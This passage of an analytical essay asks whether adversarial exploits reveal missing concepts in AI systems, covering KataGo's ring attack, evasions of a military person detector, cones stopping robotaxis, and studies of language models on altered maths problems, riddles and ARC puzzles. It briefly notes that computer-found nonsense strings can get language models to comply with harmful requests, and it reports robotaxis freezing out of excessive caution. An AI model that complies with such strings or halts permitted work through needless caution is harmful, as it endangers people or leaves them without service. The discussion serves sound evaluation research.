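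Image perturbations affect people far more strongly when they are calculated with a network trained on attacks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that perturbations from ordinary networks barely changed what people reported seeing. When the perturbations came from networks trained on attacks, and were allowed to be larger than those used in training, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture. These perturbations were still much smaller than the typical difference between two photographs.

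However, those people may not have been wrong. Elsayed and colleagues count a perturbation as fooling someone only if a person with unlimited time would still give the original label. If most people see a new object in the altered picture, perhaps the picture now shows that object. We can't check whether a picture shows a dog the way we can measure a length with a ruler or use the rules of Go to determine whether a chain is captured.

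Resistance to attacks also does not mean that a network sorts pictures as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures to which two attack-resistant classifiers confidently gave different labels, for example "lion" and "race car". Sixty participants then chose between the two labels, and ten people judged each picture. The four classifiers matched individual people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

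The figures near 50% sound worse than they are. The average across the four classifiers had to be about 50%, because whenever a person agreed with one classifier in a pair, they disagreed with the other. A classifier that labeled pictures as people do could still have matched people's choices in most of its disagreements with other classifiers, and in a simulation by Reznik and colleagues such a classifier scored about 86%. None of the real classifiers stood out from the others like that. A fairer comparison uses 17 other attack-resistant classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

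### Illusions, magic tricks and rigged rewards

Anyone with a pencil can learn to make people misjudge length. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines are equally long, but one has ordinary arrowheads at its ends and the other has backwards arrowheads that open outwards. The line with ordinary arrowheads looks shorter to most people, and the illusion works with lines of many lengths. A magician can likewise learn to pretend to pass a coin from one hand to the other, so that the audience expects to find it in an empty hand.

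These are human-executable exploits against people. A person can learn them and use them in new situations, and the errors they cause are systematic. If the ring attack shows that KataGo lacks a concept, then these exploits should show that people lack the concept of length, or of an object that stays where someone put it, which nobody believes. The parity objection is that if this inference fails for people, its defenders need to explain why it should work for machines.

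The ring attack, which is supposed to reveal a missing concept, is comparable to a visual illusion in that both need a particular arrangement. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that adversarial examples are not visual illusions, because a tiny change can make a standard network put any picture into any other category, whereas an illusion needs a particular arrangement. This is a sound distinction between illusions and computed perturbations, but it does not rule out comparing illusions with the ring attack.

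Researchers have also trained an adversary against people, much as others trained one against KataGo. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between a left and a right square, and sees a smiling face for a reward or a sad face for none. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares would give a reward. Its goal is to make the player favour one square, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the whole game.

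Training an adversary on live players would have taken far too many games, so Dezfouli and colleagues trained it against a neural network that predicted people's choices. They had trained the network on data from 484 people who played without an adversary. When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target square 70% of the time on average, although both squares had the same number of rewards. The adversary did slightly better against the network, at 76.4%. Dezfouli and colleagues report that the method also worked in a task that required people to hold back a response and in a social exchange game.

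The adversary places the target square's rewards where the player will probably find them, and uses up the other square's rewards when the player probably won't choose it. This method is easy to describe but harder to use well, because the adversary has to predict each choice, which it did with the network. An attentive person might manage a cruder version by hand.

The players' behaviour was also fairly sensible. They saw only the results of their own choices, and in those results the target square had produced a reward more often. It would be strange to say that they lacked the concept of a reward. A system can make systematic, predictable errors because someone controls the evidence it receives.

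People differ from a fixed program in how reliably such an attack works. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small networks to people's choices in two tasks of this kind and classed 36% of people as resistant. Those people had been nearly indifferent between the options beforehand. More generally, a person's starting tendencies predicted how far the adversary could move them (correlation −0.60). Every copy of a given KataGo network has the same tendencies, so an attack that works on one copy should work on the others.

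People may be vulnerable to stronger exploits that nobody has found. Reznik and colleagues relay neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each person's visual system could have its own hidden weak points, which are hard to find because researchers can't easily aim an attack at one individual. As with grandmasters' chess, people may look more robust than they are because nobody has searched them for weaknesses as thoroughly as researchers have searched KataGo.

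The best reply to the parity objection is that people can usually recognise and correct the error once someone shows it to them. After measuring the two lines, a person accepts that they are equal, even though one still looks shorter. If they need to cut a piece of wood to match, they use the measurement. Their concept of length therefore controls what they conclude and do, despite the faulty impression. Someone who sees the coin in the magician's other hand likewise understands at once that it never moved.

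KataGo has shown nothing comparable when it faces rings of stones. Its network doesn't change after a defeat, it still chose losing moves when its search used a billion visits, and its retrained versions lost to new variants of the attack.

But learning from a correction is a separate ability from having a concept. A person with severe amnesia could fall for the coin trick every morning, and we wouldn't say they lacked the concept of an object, because each time they would understand what had happened as soon as they saw the coin. So it shouldn't count against KataGo that it doesn't retain anything from its defeats. Its failure to find the right move after an enormous search is better evidence that it lacks a concept, since the search included the position of every stone and could play out what would happen to the ring.

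The ruler also gives people outside help, so a fair comparison would offer KataGo something similar. KataGo already has some such help, because its network's input marks chains that are short of liberties, yet it still misjudges rings. That makes KataGo look worse than the person with the ruler, though these marks don't show who will win the capturing race.

Seeing through one trick also doesn't protect people from the next. Magicians change their methods when an audience catches on, much as the retrained adversaries changed the shape of the ring. The difference is that people fooled by a new coin trick still assume the coin is somewhere and start looking for it, even if they have no idea where it went.

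## Language models and deployed systems

KataGo's losses to the ring attack are unusually easy to interpret, for four reasons:

- Go has exact rules, which settle what comes off the board and who wins.
- People agree about the concept. Two players who count the liberties of the same ring will get the same number.
- The victim is frozen, so researchers can give the same network the same position as often as they like.
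- Nobody disputes the loss. KataGo has no other goal that losing a game could serve.

Few other AI systems meet all four conditions. If the rules or the concept are vague, an apparent mistake may be a reasonable answer to an unclear question. If developers keep updating a system, a failure can disappear before anyone finds its cause. A system that seems to fail may also be doing what its designers wanted.

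### Eight Marines and a person detector

In *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how US Marines got past an AI people detector that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing to warn soldiers of anyone approaching. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the detector to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch it without being noticed. It stood in an exposed place, according to WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023), but all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* also tells the story.

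The Marines both invented and carried out these exploits, within a day and without an adversary program to learn from. The case meets some of the conditions that made Go a favourable case. The Marines clearly won, there is no sign that anyone changed the detector during the test, and most people would agree that a somersaulting Marine is a person.

The box is less clear evidence, because the sensor may have had no visible person to detect. A human guard would be suspicious of a box that moves and giggles, but only because guards know that boxes don't normally do either. The somersaults are therefore better evidence that the detector lacked the concept of a person, at least in the behavioural sense. Scharre blames distributional shift, which means that a system meets data unlike its training data. Six days of data on people walking probably taught the detector little about people doing somersaults.

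The story doesn't include how many walking people the detector caught on the seventh day, which matters because a broken detector would also have missed all eight Marines. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result doesn't indicate what AI could do in 2023.

### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing how to stop a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its hood (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The group was protesting the spread of Waymo's and Cruise's cars in San Francisco. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports that after the cone is placed, the car's side lights flash orange and it stays where it is until someone removes the cone.

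Anyone can learn this exploit, and the activists used it dozens of times, but it is unclear whether the cars are making a mistake when they stop. Hope (2023), in *Self-Driving Taxis Targeted by Activists in San Francisco*, wrote that the cones confuse the cars' sensors. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist interviewed by KQED, instead attributed such behaviour to caution. Developers make driving software as cautious as possible because a safety violation would be so serious, and the software then sometimes fails to drive normally even when it is safe. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), a paper Wan worked on, treats excessive caution as a class of software flaw and notes that cars from Waymo, Uber and Volvo had already shown it. But Wan studied open-source software, not the robotaxis' own, and neither robotaxi company answered KQED's questions about the cones.

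A deliberate safety rule seems the more likely explanation. An object on the hood could block a sensor or fall into traffic, so a human driver would stop too, then get out and take the cone off. The car can't do that, however well it understands cones. Trying other objects could test this explanation. If a cardboard box of the same size also stops the car, the software is probably responding to any obstruction. If only a cone works, the car may be treating it as a cone on the road ahead.

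Some of the other incidents KQED reports are better candidates for cases where the cars lacked a concept. The cars drove through yellow emergency tape and ran over fire hoses, which they would not have done by following a cautious rule. San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 cases in six months of driverless cars interfering with rescue operations. But these were accidents rather than repeatable tests, so it is hard to tell what the cars got wrong.

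### Arithmetic problems with small changes

Language models answer questions in ordinary language, and no rulebook determines what the person asking meant. Arithmetic questions are the most like Go, because a clearly worded sum has one right answer.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths questions, into templates. They made 50 versions of each problem by changing the names and numbers. A model that had memorised the originals should do worse on the new versions. They also made harder problems by adding one or two conditions, and trick problems by adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

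In one of the trick problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two of the models, o1-mini and Llama3-8B, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The researchers tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples before every question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

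| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current language models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. Their results fit this claim much better for the small models than for the large ones. Changing the names and numbers in the problems made almost no difference to GPT-4o's accuracy, and adding two conditions made little difference to o1-preview's. Adding irrelevant clauses was the only change that greatly lowered every model's accuracy.

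In a further experiment, the eight worked examples were all versions of the test problem without the irrelevant clause. Some models improved a lot, but others still did about as badly as before. Their prompts contained the right calculation eight times, and they still acted on the clause. This looks more like interference from the clause than ignorance of how to solve the problem.

The evidence that new names and numbers lower scores is weaker than it looks. With only 100 original problems, a model that gets 87% right could easily score 3 points higher or lower by chance. Ivanova and colleagues criticised the statistics on these grounds in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in an appendix that their drops aren't significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

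Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Only eight did significantly worse on the new versions. These versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for that removed the effect in four of the eight.

The remaining failures seemed to have several causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program and a computer did the sums, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. Gemma-2b's disappeared when the examples showed it how to list the known quantities first. For two other models, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. They tested only fairly small, old models, and they didn't test irrelevant clauses. But their results show that attributing every wrong answer to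 a lack of reasoning ability can be misleading.

### Whether the clauses are irrelevant

The trick problems produced the largest drops, but their answers also depend most on what the person asking meant. Someone who mentions that five kiwis were small might be hinting that those five don't count.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 forum post, tested this objection. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their trick problems, so the post used new clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6, which gave 945 usable problems. On these, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then removed every problem in which a reasonable solver might think the clause mattered. On the remaining 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0 to 2 points lower than they did without the clauses, a difference that could be due to chance.

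The post concludes that the original findings no longer describe leading models, but its results don't show that progress between 2024 and 2026 made the difference. The test had changed, and the version of GPT-4o available when the original paper came out also coped with the filtered problems.

A clause that misleads language models may also look relevant to the language model doing the filtering, which would then remove the problems that models tend to get wrong. For example, one rejected clause mentioned last month's sale price, which most people would probably ignore when working out a cost today. Claude Opus 4.6 was a less strict filter, keeping 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the drops still weren't significant. That is somewhat reassuring, but Opus is also a language model and may be misled by the same clauses.

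Ambiguity doesn't easily explain at least one failure in the original study. The task was to work out what Liam should pay now for some school supplies, given their current prices and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90. Giving the same problems to people would show which clauses are really ambiguous, but neither study did this.

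Even on a test with definite answers, an answer marked wrong isn't clear evidence that the model failed until someone has checked the question. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts checked models' apparent failures on six sets of physics problems and found the problem set at fault in 63% of the cases they audited. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the problems in each set in at least one of four attempts.

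### Riddles with the difficulty removed

In a famous puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time, which takes seven crossings. If the boat can hold all three, the farmer needs only one crossing. A model that still describes seven has answered the famous puzzle instead of the question it was given.

A person can carry out this exploit entirely by hand. Anyone who understands the idea can write a new example from another well-known puzzle, without a computer or a template.

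*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on 97 puzzles and a trivial version of each. Every model did much better on the original puzzles than on the trivial ones. For *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues wrote 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles. Eleven leading models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered ones. The comparison with people makes it less likely that the altered puzzles were just badly worded.

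In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models answered 84.9% of genuine riddles correctly but only 50.7% of questions that sounded like riddles and had plain, literal answers. When given the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked for the rest, some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models that had memorized more riddles also solved more of them (correlation 0.88).

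The high score on genuine riddles probably overstates how well the models reason, because some of the answers came from memory. The low score may understate it, because a memorised answer can keep a model from finding an easy one. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although they know it was Noah.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* includes a good way to tell whether a model fails a trivial puzzle because it can't do the reasoning or because the puzzle resembles a famous one. The researchers had language models rewrite each puzzle with a new setting and wording but the same logic. A model that fails the version resembling the famous puzzle but solves the rewritten one can evidently do the reasoning. Its error would still be systematic, and anyone could still exploit it, but it would be wrong to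 explain the error by a missing concept.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

When a person defines a concept well, we often take it as a sign that they understand it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked when this is justified. The title refers to the fake villages that Goodfellow and colleagues had compared image classifiers to.

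They describe a concept as a function f\* that gives 1 for every correct use of the concept and 0 for every incorrect one. Someone's understanding of the concept is another function, f, which may differ from f\*. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few good questions can rule out all the usual misunderstandings. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone, S:

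if f is a way that people might understand the concept, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A language model might misunderstand a concept in ways no person would. It could then correctly answer every question in a test that would show understanding in a person, and still be wrong elsewhere. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls this Potemkin understanding. A rule for counting liberties in Go that works for everything except large rings would be an example.

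As an initial test of understanding, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. The models then had to recognise, write and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed about 28% of the recognition tasks, 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly said that its own words didn't rhyme.

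The paper's recognition figure of 0.55 is a doubled error rate, scaled so that random guessing scores 1. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critical forum post, calls this figure inflated and halves all the paper's figures. But the paper says it doubled only the recognition figures, so the 40% rates should not be halved.

The post's other objections are stronger. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, and the researchers didn't measure how often people who give a correct definition also make these mistakes. They say only that people who understand the concepts wouldn't make the mistakes in their examples. Some of the concepts are also much less clear-cut than liberties. For the psychology questions, experts judged whether 40 Reddit posts showed particular biases, and reasonable people could disagree about those judgments.

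The formal definition is also strict, since a single wrong answer makes f different from f\*. By that standard, a poet who once miscounts the syllables in a haiku doesn't understand haiku. The definition needs to allow for slips, which brings back the distinction between competence and performance.

Another of their tests doesn't require experts to agree on the correct labels. The researchers asked a model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked it whether what it had written was an example. If the two answers conflict, one must be wrong. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases. Two models that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so in only about 2%.

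The newer kind of model still had the problem. When models wrote questions, answered them and graded the answers, o3-mini's grade conflicted with the expected one 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o.

### A stricter test in 2026

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the same idea to puzzles with more exact rules. The puzzles come from ARC, a well-known reasoning test. Each one shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues added five further tasks:

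- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows it
- make up a new pair that does
- repair a pair that doesn't
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of 400 puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five further tasks on only 38% to 58% of them. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, none of the five models tested passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time.

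Much of the first drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models did better than they would have if the tasks were independent, because a puzzle that is easy in one form tends to be easy in the others.

A more informative comparison used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every task. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given all five tasks once, and in 20.2% when given a single kind of task five times. Switching between tasks therefore exposed some extra failures, but repetition alone would probably have exposed most of them. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one full run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. These results suggest unreliability at least as much as a concept that works in one task and is missing in another.

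Beger and colleagues emphasise that models often contradicted a rule they had programmed correctly. When a model's program was correct but its answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. Low agreement is expected here, because a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program. The figure mainly rules out that the models were consistently following a slightly different rule. The models also did each task in a new conversation, without seeing the program they had written, so they had to work out the rule again every time.

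A model that can write a correct program for a rule has the rule available in some form. There is no similar evidence that KataGo has a concept that covers large rings. The failures in *PotARCin* are therefore weaker evidence of a missing concept than KataGo's are, even though they are easy to produce. They are also open to dispute, because a few example grids may fit more than one rule and *PotARCin* didn't test people on all five tasks.

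### Strings that only a computer can find

A computer can also search for strings of apparent nonsense that make a language model answer wrongly. These strings are the text equivalent of the static that fools image classifiers.

Once a computer has found a string, anyone can type it, much as volunteers copied computed lines onto photographs, but the typed copy is exact. If the same string works with many questions, a person could memorise it and use it without a computer. It would then fit the definition of a human-executable exploit. But the person wouldn't know why it works and couldn't invent another, whereas someone who understands the trick with the farmer's boat can invent as many as they like.

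Whether an attack is readable or nonsense doesn't settle what it reveals about a model's concepts. A model may answer a readable question wrongly because the question is ambiguous. A nonsense string, like a computed change to a picture, may exploit either a quirk of one network or a weakness that many share. Both kinds of attack can also get models to comply with harmful requests they were trained to refuse, but that doesn't show that a model lacks the concept of harm.

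### When a failure disappears

A failure can disappear because developers build a better model. In the original arithmetic study, two extra conditions cut Phi-3-mini's score by more than half but hardly affected the later o1-preview. That model's success counts against the same paper's broader claim that language models as a kind can't reason, though it doesn't show that Phi-3-mini could.

If an old model passes a corrected version of a test, the inference drawn from the original test had little support. GPT-4o's results on the filtered trick problems suggest that this was the case, although the filter leaves some doubt.

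A failure can also disappear because the answers have entered the training data, in which case success shows very little about the model's concepts. Beger and colleagues note that the developers of Claude Opus 4.6 reported training it on the public ARC puzzles. This training could partly explain the much lower scores on the 50 new puzzles, though the researchers also think those puzzles are harder.

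The arithmetic and riddle studies each used a prepared set of questions. KataGo learned to beat the original ring attack, and researchers found the weakness again only when they trained new adversaries to look for it. A language model that now passes an old test hasn't faced that kind of search, so its success is weaker evidence that the underlying problem has gone than surviving such a search would be.
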